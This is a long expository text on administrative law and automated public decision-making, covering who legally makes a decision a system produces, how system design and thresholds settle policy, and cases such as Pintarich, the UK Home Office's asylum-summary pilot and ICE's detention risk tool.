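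The ruling also distinguished between the legal bases for processing data and for making automated decisions, which authorities easily confuse. The law on the employment service described the agency's tasks clearly enough to let it process these data, including health data, to estimate job prospects. But that law evidently did not authorise automated decisions with the safeguards that Article 22 requires. The lower court still had to consider whether another rule did. If the score turned out to be decisive and no such rule existed, the use of AMAS would be prohibited, however useful the advisers found it. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, see the system as a case in which the search for efficiency and objectivity put data protection, transparency and procedural fairness at risk.

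Under the IBM test, placing a job-seeker in a group probably does not change her legal position, so she might have had no separate decision to contest until the AMS refused her a course. Under Article 22, she could object to the score much earlier.

### The Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews

In 2024, the British Home Office tested a language model tool that summarises the transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The department described the tool as an aid that does not and cannot replace any part of the decision-making process. Its evaluation compared officials who had the summaries with officials who did not, in two offices over two eight-week phases. Sixty officials used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 officials worked without it in each phase. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

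Officials with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 per cent, so the work presumably took a little over 70 minutes without them. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results in both groups. None of the officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. In a survey after the first phase, 77 per cent said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought they contained the right amount of information, and 23 per cent were not fully confident in them. Only 26 officials answered, so the last figure represents about six people. The department also acknowledges that participants reported their own times and that the offices were not representative.

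The error rate matters most. Technical specialists checked every summary before any official saw it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The reassuring results on decision quality therefore apply only to the summaries that passed this check, and the pilot did not test whether officials would have noticed the defects in the others. Without the specialists, about one case in eleven could begin with a flawed summary. If the Home Office kept them, their working time would offset part of the 23 minutes saved. The British campaign group Open Rights Group adds in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that nobody knows how the errors were distributed by nationality, language or complexity of the case. The Home Office says that the pilot was too small to test fully for different effects on different groups.

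The legal tests do not fit this tool well. SCHUFA concerned a probability that pointed towards an answer, whereas a summary need not suggest any outcome. It would be hard to show that a refusal draws strongly on a summary when the official can easily open the full transcript. Under the UK's Article 22A, an official who reads the transcript and weighs the evidence is meaningfully involved, so the Article 22C safeguards do not apply. The case for meaningful involvement is weaker when an official relies on the summary for a person she has never met, because she did not select the evidence she weighs. But she still chooses the outcome, and a court might well find that sufficient.

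In April 2026, an MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris replied that decision-makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim. The software issues no decisions, but an official can still base one on its summary. In a March answer, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Norris had described the tool as one the department had piloted to date.

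Asylum-seekers are in a poor position to notice a mistake. A legal opinion reported by EIN, a British information service on immigration law, warns that the summaries may "filter out" crucial information. According to the opinion, the department appears neither to show applicants the output nor to tell them that it will use AI. An applicant's lawyer could still use the transcript to argue that the official ignored an important statement, but could not discover from it that the summary had left the statement out.

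Some officials in the pilot said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple, and said they could reconsider this. Adding them would let an official check a doubtful sentence in seconds, but to find a statement the summary omitted, she would still have to read the transcript, which is the work the tool is meant to shorten. If the Home Office responded to the time savings by expecting more decisions per day, officials would have less time to read transcripts.

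## Who legally makes the decision when a system produces it

Suppose the city's program sends the resident with arthritis a letter granting her €6,500, and no caseworker has read her file. The letter may be a valid decision that no person made, or it may have no legal effect. If the decision is valid, lawyers must still establish whose it is, which they call attribution. Even if it is the city's, it may be unclear whether the caseworker, the head of the housing office or only the city as an organisation must answer for it. The meaning of "decision" also varies between laws, as the SCHUFA ruling on scores illustrates.

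### The letter to Mr Pintarich

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest, which the law allowed if, for example, special circumstances made this fair and reasonable. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, received the request and discussed it with Pintarich by telephone. Celantano noted that Pintarich should pay the tax "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would all be over, and he asked for this in writing to show his bank.

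Celantano typed details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name and sent it without Celantano reading it. According to the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. This was only about A$17,000 more than the tax alone. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on time. In February, Celantano told the accountant that he was still reviewing the request about the interest. The office later called the letter an error, and in 2016 it waived only part of the interest. Pintarich argued in court that the office had already used its power to waive interest in December 2014 and could not use it again.

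Pintarich lost by two votes to one in the Federal Court of Australia (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). All three judges agreed that he had given the letter its natural reading. But the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that there had been no decision to waive the interest. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), they required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. Celantano had reached a conclusion about the payment date but none about the interest. He had full authority to waive it, but thought the matter was not his to decide because he wrongly believed that his limit was A$75,000.

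The majority took their test from a 1999 refugee case, in which a tribunal member had certainly made up his mind and the dispute was about when his decision became final. They admitted that their result might seem unfair and that people might no longer be able to rely on official letters. But they considered the circumstances unusual, and they expected an authority to produce evidence if it claimed to have sent a letter without reaching a conclusion.

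Justice Kerr, in dissent, accepted the test as a description of what decisions usually involve, but thought it "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because agencies already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. A person who gets a tax demand from a dog catcher can safely ignore it, but Celantano had the authority and the file, and he intended to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back from the typist with a mistake, and signs it without checking. He also found it artificial to treat the payment date in the letter as a decision but not the payout figure next to it.

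The strongest point in favour of the majority is that a typing accident should not cost the public about A$335,000. But the tax office could have avoided this result by arguing that the letter was a decision with a serious legal error, which an authority may in some circumstances treat as having no effect and make again. It chose not to. That argument would at least have focused the case on the office's mistake, whereas the majority's test made the outcome depend on what Celantano had been thinking, which Pintarich could not have known. The court also refused to let Pintarich argue for the first time on appeal that the letter was a contract or a binding promise.

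The High Court, Australia's highest court, declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018. In a commentary for practitioners, The Tax Institute (2018) complained that debating whether a decision had been made was of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

The majority's prediction that such cases would be rare probably no longer holds. Celantano's system filled in a fixed template, so correcting the template once could have fixed all later letters. A language model writes a new letter each time, and any of them may contain a sentence that the official never intended. An official who approves forty drafts in an afternoon may have reached a conclusion about each, but it is uncertain whether deciding to approve a draft counts as one, because the majority did not decide how much thinking a mental process requires. The judge at first instance had asked for more, namely deliberation,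 assessment or analysis of the application.

### Whether a decision needs a human will

German lawyers have long discussed a similar problem. Their Administrative Procedure Act defines an administrative act as a measure by which an authority regulates an individual case with direct legal effect outside the administration. On a traditional view, such a measure is a declaration of will, and only people can form a will, so a machine's output is not an administrative act unless a person adopts it. Others argue that officials formed the will earlier, when they chose the program, approved its rules and decided to let the results go out, and that each notice carries out that will.

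Section 35a settled the practical question in 2017 by recognising fully automated acts, but the theoretical question remains open. One can read the provision as confirming that the will lies in the program, or as requiring no human will. The difference is small for fixed rules, because an official who approves a rule paying 80 per cent of costs has in a sense willed a payment of €5,200 for a €6,500 shower. If she instead installs a model trained on old files, she has willed that it produce results, but it is a stretch to claim that she willed any particular result.

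A mismatch between what an official intended and what a letter states matters less in German law, because courts interpret an administrative act as a reasonable recipient would understand it. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, took the same approach to automated declarations in 2012, in a dispute over an online flight booking. A customer had typed "noch unbekannt" (still unknown) in place of the second passenger's name, and the airline's system had confirmed the booking. The court held that the declaration came from the company using the computer, and that its meaning depended on how a human recipient could understand it, not on how the system would process it.

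Under this approach, the resident's letter would be a decision to pay €6,500. It would be unlawful, because nobody had used the city's discretion, but it would take effect unless the city withdrew it. If she had ordered the shower in reliance on the letter and could not reasonably cancel, German law would normally protect her. The city could at any time correct an obvious slip, such as a grant of €65,000 under an ordinance with an €8,000 ceiling. German law therefore treats the absence of thought as a defect in the decision, whereas the Australian majority concluded that it meant there was no decision.

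Austria's Constitutional Court was even more explicit in a 1987 ruling on what people then called computer decisions. According to the bill's explanatory notes published by the Austrian Parliament, it held that the constitution does not require a decision to be traceable to the "im psychischen Bereich abspielende Willensbildung" (formation of will taking place in the mind) of a particular person. To preserve legal protection, the court reasoned, Parliament may not deny the status of a decision to something that settles a person's legal position, because people would then have nothing to challenge. An authority also may not use automation to obscure its own role. The decision's text must make clear which authority issued it, and that authority must in fact have initiated it.

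### Why a program cannot stand in for the minister

If a system's output is a decision, someone has to make it the act of whoever holds the power to decide. Statutes usually give a power to a particular minister, council or officer, who must exercise it personally unless the law provides otherwise. One exception is delegation, in which the holder hands the power to another person or body, generally because a statute permits it. England's Local Government Act 1972 allows a council to act through a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council. A program is none of these, so an English council could not rely on that provision to delegate decisions on home grants to a program.

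The other exception is the Carltona principle, named after a company whose factory the British government requisitioned during the Second World War. The company objected that a civil servant had made the order and the minister had never considered the matter himself. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1943. Lord Greene explained that ministers have too many functions to perform personally, so Parliament must expect their officials to perform them. An official's decision therefore counts as the minister's own, and nothing has been delegated. The minister answers to Parliament for it, including for giving an important matter to someone too junior to handle it.

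Both of Lord Greene's reasons seem to extend to software. A ministry that receives two million applications cannot look at each one, and a minister can answer to Parliament for choosing a bad system just as for choosing an incompetent official. But the principle assumes that someone in the department decides under the minister's authority. That person holds an office, owes duties, and can refuse an unlawful instruction or refer a difficult case to a superior. Software does none of this as an office-holder, even if it is programmed to pass on unusual files. Carltona allows officials to decide on the minister's behalf, and allowing software to decide without an official would extend the principle.

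A statute can also override the principle. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that a 1973 order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, was invalid because the law required the Secretary of State to consider such cases personally and a junior minister had done so instead. A court that enforces a requirement about which minister considers a case is unlikely to assume that Parliament did not mind whether any person considered it.

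An authority can also describe the system as a tool, like a stamp or a calculator, rather than as a stand-in. The English Court of Appeal came close to this view in *Donaldson* (2016). HMRC, the British tax authority, could charge daily penalties for a late tax return if it "decided" that they should be payable. It had made one general decision to charge them whenever a return was three months late, and computers applied that decision to individual taxpayers. The court held that HMRC did not have to decide separately for each taxpayer. The tool argument works well when an authority has settled the answer in advance, because it is possible to identify who chose it. The argument is weaker when the system weighs the circumstances, because the authority then has to explain which human choice the result carries out.

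### Statutes that assign the output to the authority

The tool argument did not help HMRC when a statute named an officer. The Taxes Management Act 1970 required "an officer of the Board", meaning an official of the tax authority, to determine some penalties. In *Khan Properties* (2017), the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, held that a computer was not such an officer and that a penalty it issued without an officer's determination was invalid. Other tribunal judges raised similar doubts about automated notices telling people to file a tax return, but in December 2019 the Upper Tribunal did not require an identifiable officer to have given the notice.

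In section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, Parliament allowed HMRC itself to do anything an HMRC officer may do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". The section applies as if it had always been in force, so it also validated old penalties, except for taxpayers who had already won in court before 11 March 2020. Taxpayers with pending appeals lost an argument that had worked for others a few months earlier. The government presented the section as confirming what everyone had assumed.

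Australia uses a different technique, which lawyers call deeming: the law treats something as true for legal purposes whether or not it is true in fact. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, who heads the responsible department, arrange to use computer programs under the Secretary's control for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions. The law then treats a program's decision as the Secretary's. In his dissent in the Federal Court of Australia, Kerr mentioned a similar provision in the Business Names Registration Act 2011. The British Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation.

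Section 6A largely removes the Pintarich problem for fully automated decisions, because the decision no longer depends on anyone's mental process. Its effect is less clear when a statute requires the decision-maker to be "satisfied" of something, as the Australian rule on waiving interest did. Section 6A treats the program's decision as the Secretary's but does not expressly treat the Secretary as satisfied. Another Australian statute provides that when a power is delegated to a person, the delegate's own opinion or state of mind is enough. That provision is difficult to apply to a program, because a program is not a person to whom the power was delegated. A court could read section 6A as covering the state of mind too, since the section would otherwise achieve little in much of social security law. But the court would then be treating the Secretary as convinced of facts that no human had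 considered.

Deeming does not make a decision correct, either. From 2015, the Australian government's "robodebt" scheme used averaged annual income to claim that benefit recipients owed money, with little or no human checking. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not support the debt before the court. Section 6A, which was already in force when the scheme began, could establish whose demand it was but could not supply the missing evidence.

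The words "under the Secretary's control" may also be harder to satisfy than they look. A department controls a program of fixed rules that its own staff maintain. If it rents a language model and the supplier replaces the model overnight, the department may not know that its decisions have changed. A claimant could argue that the condition for deeming was no longer met, although a court might accept the department's ability to switch the system off as sufficient control.

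### Who answers for the result

Article 14 of Italy's Law 132/2025 confines AI to a supporting role in public decisions and protects the autonomy and decision-making power of the person, who remains "l'unica responsabile" (the only one responsible) for decisions and procedures in which AI was used. The rule mainly prevents an official from blaming the software. It probably does not release the public body from liability, because Article 28 of the constitution extends officials' civil liability to the state and other public bodies.

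Holding an official responsible is useful only if the official could have acted differently. A caseworker who gets forty AI drafts a day and is solely responsible for each may end up taking the blame for a purchasing decision made by others. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs a crash, the nearest human absorbs responsibility for a system they had little control over. Article 14 also requires public bodies to adopt technical, organisational and training measures, within existing budgets, so that staff can use AI responsibly. It does not specify whether "the person" is the caseworker who examined the file or the manager who signed the decision, and in an Italian office these are often different people.

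Austrian law also requires a person to be involved. Under § 18(3) AVG, an official must currently approve every written decision, even one that a machine produces in large numbers, and without that approval no decision exists. This resembles the majority's view in Pintarich, except that an approval leaves a record, whereas the conclusion the majority required may exist only in someone's head. An Austrian official who had approved the Pintarich letter without reading it would probably have issued a decision.

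The proposed § 18a would replace approval of each decision with the authority's "bestimmender Einfluss" (determining influence) over the process. The phrase comes from the Constitutional Court's 1987 ruling, which relied on one from 1980. In the 1980 ruling, the court had accepted that an automated result can be traced to the competent authority's will if the competent office approves either the printout or a program that leaves the computer staff no room to decide. Austria's highest administrative court later held that an outside contractor may do the programming and enter the data.

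According to the Austrian Parliament's notes, an official such as the head of the authority can approve a system with fixed rules once, because the rules determine every result in advance. The notes describe this as insufficient for machine learning, since even the authority may be unable to reconstruct or exactly predict a result. Besides running the test phase, the authority would need to understand the training data, have officials check samples, and be able to stop the process where this is technically possible. If the law changed, an official would have to approve the adapted system again after a new test. The authority would need to be able to make a well-founded forecast, but not to predict each result exactly.

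Predicting a system's decisions connects the head of the office to them less closely than approving a rule does. The head can correctly predict that a model will grant about 70 per cent of applications without having any idea what it will do with the resident's application. In its *Offener Brief AVG*, the digital-rights group epicenter.works accepts full automation for clearly limited, low-risk procedures based on rules, but objects that the reform does not take sufficient account of how differently language models work. Its longer criticism, *Beilage Offener Brief*, describes opacity and bias as inherent in the technology, so that choosing a better supplier would not remove them. The notes set stricter requirements for learning systems than for fixed rules, which partly answers these criticisms. Whether any current language model could pass the test depends on how strictly courts interpret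 "well-founded".

ÖRAK, the Austrian bar association, accepts that a human need not approve each automated decision, but wants final responsibility to lie with a human. It criticises the draft bill for attributing decisions only to "the authority". The criticism of the wording is fair, but the gap in substance is smaller, because an official would have to approve the system and others would have to check its results. However, these officials would be responsible for the system as a whole, and the bill leaves most rules about that responsibility to the law on how authorities organise themselves. An Austrian resident could find out which authority had refused her but might never learn who had approved the system.

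An automated decision never comes into existence if it has no legal basis or lacks the electronic official signature linking it to the authority. If the authority lacks determining influence, however, the decision is merely unlawful. Oddly, the condition meant to make the decision the authority's own therefore carries a weaker sanction than the signature requirement. Perhaps the drafters wanted to spare people the uncertainty of decisions that might turn out years later never to have existed. In an extreme case, such as an outside company issuing decisions in the authority's name on its own initiative, the 1987 ruling would still prevent those decisions from being treated as merely unlawful.

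### Canada's visa officers

Canadian courts have faced these questions mostly in cases where an official signed the decision. The immigration department uses Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel that displays data from many visa applications side by side and helps officers write their notes, including standard wording for refusals. The department says Chinook does not use AI or make decisions. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an officer had refused a work permit, and the applicant argued that the decision was based on artificial intelligence.

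The Federal Court of Canada rejected this. It accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. The decision would stand if it was reasonable in light of the record, whether or not AI was used. The court reasoned that any other test would put process above substance.

This approach spares judges from working out how much of a decision came from a machine. But once there was an officer, the court largely assumed that the officer had made the decision. An applicant has only the reasons and the record to show that the officer never engaged with her case, and standard refusal wording reads the same whether the officer thought for an hour or for ten seconds. The same logic would presumably apply if a language model wrote the reasons, which would look more individual without being better evidence that a person had considered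 her file.

In Canada, the rules on who decides are stricter for judges than for the departments whose decisions the Federal Court reviews. The Canadian Judicial Council stated in October 2024, in guidelines summarised by the legal news site Mondaq, that judges may not delegate decision-making to a law clerk, an assistant or a computer program, however capable. It treats proofreading and dictation as acceptable help. In September 2025 the Federal Court committed not to use AI in its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. For departments, the government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making allows automated decisions, but requires most federal departments to announce beforehand that a system will make or assist a decision and to explain the result afterwards. The directive does not have the force of a statute, but a department that ignores it may find it harder to persuade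 a court that its decision was reasonable.

### For and against deeming

The main argument for deeming provisions is certainty. The resident needs to know whether she can order the shower, and a bank that lends against an official letter needs to know that the letter counts as a decision. Kerr pointed out that the bank's interests were also at stake in Pintarich, though nobody had raised them in court. A deemed decision also gives people something to appeal against and a body to sue, without first having to prove how the letter was produced. If automated refusals were not decisions, people would first have to ask the authority to make one, which is a poor remedy for someone who needs the money this month.

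The objection is that the fiction conceals whether anybody looked at the applicant's case. A letter that begins "The Secretary has decided" suggests that somebody did. If nobody did, she may have a strong ground of challenge, because a body that never weighed anything has not exercised its discretion, but she will not raise it if she does not suspect that this happened. Deeming can also let automation spread without debate. Section 6A covers "any purposes" for which the Secretary may make decisions, so no legislator had to consider separately whether a program should judge hardship or only calculate a rate.

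These objections are serious, but they concern concealment and breadth, which a legislature can address without losing the certainty. It can limit deeming to decisions it has found suitable for automation and require the authority to tell people that no human appraised their case. The Austrian bill requires this notice in each letter and lets people bring in a human by objecting, without giving reasons. The bill the government introduced also rules out full automation in proceedings that began before the authority published its list of automated matters. An earlier draft published by the Austrian Parliament would have let people opt out at the start of the procedure, but the bill's list of safeguards no longer includes this.

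Pintarich would also have fared better under the Austrian rules, had they applied to his tax debt. His letter would have counted as fully automated, because Celantano started the process by entering data and no official checked the text before it went out. If a regulation had allowed automation, the letter would have been a binding decision. The tax office could have corrected its mistake on its own initiative, but only within two months and while respecting his acquired rights as far as possible. The letter was dated 8 December 2014, and Celantano did not tell the accountant that the interest was still open until 23 February 2015, about two weeks too late.

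## How a system's design takes over or ties up discretion

An official who approves a system once, as the Austrian bill would allow, also accepts many choices its designers have already made, including what the program looks for, where it finds its data and how high a score must be. The designers may never have read the ordinance, and they rarely think of themselves as deciding anyone's grant, but their choices can settle more cases than a caseworker handles in her career.

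### From caseworkers to designers

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that welfare workers, police officers and other staff who deal directly with the public make policy, because their routines and shortcuts determine what people actually receive. He called them street-level bureaucrats. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, examined how this power changed when two large Dutch agencies introduced computers.

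Officials in the student-grants department originally judged for themselves whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough. They sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. At first, in the mid-1960s, computers only stored records and printed decisions. But every automated step needed standard input from the step before it, so the department had to define fixed categories for things its staff had judged for themselves. By the early 1980s officials could only accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law specified the assessment in detail, and data-entry staff replaced the officials who had awarded grants.

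Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. Cameras and a central collection agency then took over most cases and applied fixed amounts, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis call an agency whose software decides individual cases a system-level bureaucracy. Its influential staff are the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who decide how to define vague terms and which databases to connect. The designers of the student-grants software, for example, translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Connecting the tax office's computers to the grants office's creates pressure to use one definition of income for both, even if parliament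 had reasons for two.

The change had advantages, since software does not take into account who has come by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when it supported only part of the work, because officials then relied on it too heavily. They suggest that the middle stage, in which an official works at a screen, may be the worst of the three for the rule of law. Most public bodies that use AI today are at that stage.

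Their evidence comes from two agencies that processed huge numbers of similar cases under if-then rules, and they explicitly excluded work such as teaching and nursing. They also thought that laws which only list interests to weigh would be hard to automate, a limit that statistical and language models have weakened. In an update, Zouridis and Bovens (2020) extend the idea to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and choose when to intervene.

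Frontline staff keep some influence, however. A caseworker who knows that a score of three for bathing leads to a grant can enter a three. When most people are unsure how a system will behave, discretion also tends to shift to those who understand it, such as the one analyst who knows why the scores jumped in March.

### Design choices that settle policy

Suppose the home-adaptation city trains a model on its closed files and lets the score determine who gets a grant. The designers must first choose what the model predicts. The ordinance's test is whether an impairment substantially restricts daily life, but no database records that. They could use past approvals as a stand-in, but the model would then learn how strict officials used to be, including in years when the money ran out. If they used falls instead, the model would rank people with poor balance above the resident with arthritis,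 who is in pain and cannot climb into her bathtub.

They must also choose which data count. A resident who never applied for a care grade may look less restricted than a neighbour who did. Treating an empty field as a zero creates a rule that people who have not dealt with the care insurer are healthy. A programmer could write that rule in a few seconds, even though probably no councillor would vote for it.

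Another choice is the default, meaning what happens when nobody intervenes. If the program cannot read an application, it could send the application to a caseworker, hold it, or refuse it automatically. The form on the caseworker's screen can open with "refuse" already selected.

Finally, designers determine how much effort an override takes. A program might let a caseworker accept a recommended refusal with one click but require a written explanation and a superior's approval to grant the application instead. Officials' responses to advice also depend on factors such as workload and their own beliefs, but designers can directly change the steps an override requires.

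### The threshold in numbers

The threshold, the score above which the city approves an application, is the easiest choice to work through. Suppose 1,000 residents apply, and 300 of them really are substantially restricted. The average grant costs €6,000. The designers can set a low or a high threshold for the same model.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 250 |
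| Rightly approved | 270 | 215 |
| Wrongly approved | 130 | 35 |
| Restricted but refused | 30 | 85 |
| Cost of grants | €2.4 million | €1.5 million |

The model makes 120 mistakes (88 per cent accuracy) with the high threshold and 160 (84 per cent) with the low one. An analyst told to maximise accuracy will choose the high threshold. But accuracy gives equal weight to refusing a woman who cannot wash and to paying a man who could have managed without the money.

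Moving from the high to the low threshold adds 150 approvals, of which 55 are right and 95 are wrong. The low threshold is preferable if wrongly refusing a restricted resident is more than about 1.7 times (95/55) as bad as wrongly paying someone else. The data cannot show how bad one error is relative to the other. The ordinance doesn't show this either, because it gives the city no power to pay people who fail the condition and no reason to treat people who meet it as failing it.

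The choice of threshold also affects the budget. Paying all 300 restricted residents would cost €1.8 million. If the council budgeted exactly that amount, the low threshold would exceed the budget by €600,000, while the high one would leave €300,000 unspent and 85 qualified residents without a grant. The low threshold costs €900,000 more than the high one and reaches 55 more qualified residents, or about €16,400 for each additional resident.

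This conflict is sharpest when the city uses the score to decide cases for which it gives little guidance. The city could avoid much of the conflict by having a therapist visit the 150 applicants whose scores lie between the two thresholds. If a visit cost €200 and the therapist always judged correctly, the city would spend €30,000 on visits and €1.83 million on grants. It would approve 305 people, 270 of them rightly, and only 30 restricted residents would miss out. The council would still have to decide how many visits to pay for.

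In practice, nobody would know that there are 300 restricted applicants. To estimate the errors, the city would need to carefully assess a random sample of applicants, including people it had refused. Otherwise it would notice mainly the overpayments, since auditors look for these and refused applicants often don't contest the decision. An office that sees mainly overpayments will probably keep raising the threshold.

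### Who had the power to choose

Setting a threshold that moves €900,000 is a policy choice, and the council is the obvious body to make it because it adopted the ordinance and votes on the budget. The head of the housing office might also have the power, if she could lawfully issue the same rule as a written guideline, for example that a care grade of two normally shows a substantial restriction. An analyst usually has no such power, so if he keeps the software's default value, nobody with authority has chosen it. A German court could reasonably ask whether the city had used its discretion at all when it set up the system, even if the value was defensible.

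Suppliers make the problem worse. A company that sells the same product to forty cities may have trained it on other cities' files, chosen the default threshold and reserved the right to update the model. If the contract treats these details as trade secrets, the city cannot change the policy or explain it. The company answers to its shareholders and, at most, to the city for breach of contract, so the city's voters cannot hold it to account.

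A supplier's work can determine the result without anybody intending it, as happened in Arkansas. In 2016 the state replaced nurses' judgement about how much home care disabled people needed with an algorithm. Litigation revealed that the software company had implemented a version that did not account for diabetes problems, and that the program handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, mostly to people's disadvantage. The department was legally responsible for the resulting cuts in care, but nobody there had decided to disregard diabetes. A state court later barred the system because the department had not properly announced the change.

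A city can reduce this risk when it buys the system by insisting on the right to set the threshold itself, test the model on its own files and receive notice before each update. These terms are much easier to obtain before the city signs the contract than after its staff depend on the product.

### Guidelines and fettering

A threshold chosen by the right body is a policy, but the city can still apply it unlawfully. In English law, the House of Lords addressed this problem in *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970). The Board had discretion to subsidise new industrial equipment, and it refused to subsidise any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, challenged the refusal and lost. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry with many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule,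 provided it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The Board had listened to British Oxygen and had not changed its mind.

The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reached a similar position that year in *Crédit foncier de France*, a case about housing improvement subsidies. An authority with discretion may adopt guidelines, but it must still examine each person's situation, and it may depart from the guidelines because of that situation or in the general interest. Applicants can also rely on the guidelines in court. In Dutch law, as Bovens and Zouridis note, officials must ask in every case whether to apply a policy rule. A German official who never asks whether to apply a guideline, because she believes it binds her, commits the error of non-use.

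These doctrines do not prevent the city from using a threshold, which, like the £25 limit, makes a large number of decisions consistent. They matter once officials stop considering departures from the threshold. Courts can infer a binding policy from what an agency does, whatever it calls its instructions. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a case about immigration detention, the New York federal judge Hellerstein collected examples. In one, the US telecommunications regulator had used a schedule of fines in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only eight.

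A model's output works as an internal policy if the authority applies the same cut-off to everyone and officials hardly ever depart from it. A high rate of agreement isn't enough to show this, since officials may agree because the recommendations are good. A better check is to look at files with a strong reason to depart, such as a recent stroke that the data do not yet reflect. If officials follow the score in those cases too, the cut-off binds them.

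British Oxygen knew the £25 limit and could explain why it made little sense for a company that buys cylinders by the hundred thousand, but a resident cannot argue with a model's several hundred numerical weights. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that agencies publish their decision trees, forms and checklists online. For a model that learns from data, the city would have to publish what the model predicts, which data it uses, what the threshold is and who set it, and the estimated errors from the table above.

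French law requires larger authorities to publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. Since 2020 the Council of State has also allowed people to challenge general guidance, written or not, that can noticeably affect them. A threshold might well qualify. In England, the Supreme Court held in *Lumba* (2011) that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining foreign prisoners after their sentences ended under an unpublished, almost blanket policy that contradicted its published one. An office that publishes a generous guideline but uses a strict model would be making a similar mistake. Publishing fraud-detection rules can help people cheat, but few applicants could exploit the threshold for a level shower.

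The law on consultation is weaker. Many countries have no general duty to consult the public on internal guidelines. American agencies must publish a proposed rule and invite comments if it creates new rights or duties, but they need not do so for general statements of policy. Bovens and Zouridis suggested reviewing the consequences of automating a rule before doing so, and setting up panels of the people affected. The city could hold one committee meeting where disability groups discuss the two columns of the table.

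To stay open to exceptions, the city needs a way to get information outside the model's data to someone who can act on it. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses and a guarantee that a staff member will assess a person's situation on request. The guarantee helps people who know that their case is unusual, but many do not, so a caseworker should also read the free-text part of each application before the city refuses it.

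An official has to sign a change to a written guideline, but a supplier can update a system without that signature, and people may then be refused who would have been approved under the previous version. The city should run both versions on the same old files. If the results differ substantially in who gets a grant, it should treat the update as a change of policy, which needs a new decision and a new publication.

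### A tool that could no longer recommend release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a tool that became an extreme example of this problem. Under federal law, the government "may" detain many of the people it is trying to deport, or release them on a bond of at least $1,500 or on parole. An officer can release someone who shows that they are no danger and will probably attend their hearing. Hellerstein cites a Supreme Court ruling that read similar wording as requiring some individual consideration, and another that allowed reasonable presumptions and general rules.

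According to the complaint in a lawsuit brought by the civil-liberties group NYCLU, ICE introduced a risk-assessment tool in 2013 that could recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017, so the tool could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. NYCLU (2020) alleged that supervisors in New York almost always ordered detention. The algorithm was secret until Evans and Koulish obtained it and published it in *Manipulating Risk* (2020).

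David Hausman, a researcher at Stanford who analysed ICE's records for the plaintiffs, compared decisions in the New York office before and after 5 June 2017. The office had previously released about 16 per cent of people and set a bond for another 13 per cent. Afterwards it released under 2 per cent and set a bond in four cases out of 6,901. Among people whom the tool rated as a low danger and a low flight risk, the office released or offered bond to 409 of 874 (47 per cent) before that date and 12 of 322 (under 4 per cent) after it.

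ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. It said that officers considered each case, that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 were of people with convictions or pending criminal charges, and that more people were missing their hearings nationally. These points could explain part of the overall fall, but they do little to explain the fall in the low-risk group. ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* adds that ICE also changed the tool to presume that many people were high-risk. If so, those who still received a low rating should have been easier to release than before.

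The figures do not show how much of the change came from the software. Officers kept the legal power to release people, the tool was used nationally, and the plaintiffs accused the New York office of adopting its own blanket policy at about the same time. The software and the alleged policy probably reinforced each other. Once the release option was removed from the tool, an officer who wanted to release someone had to act without its support and persuade a supervisor.

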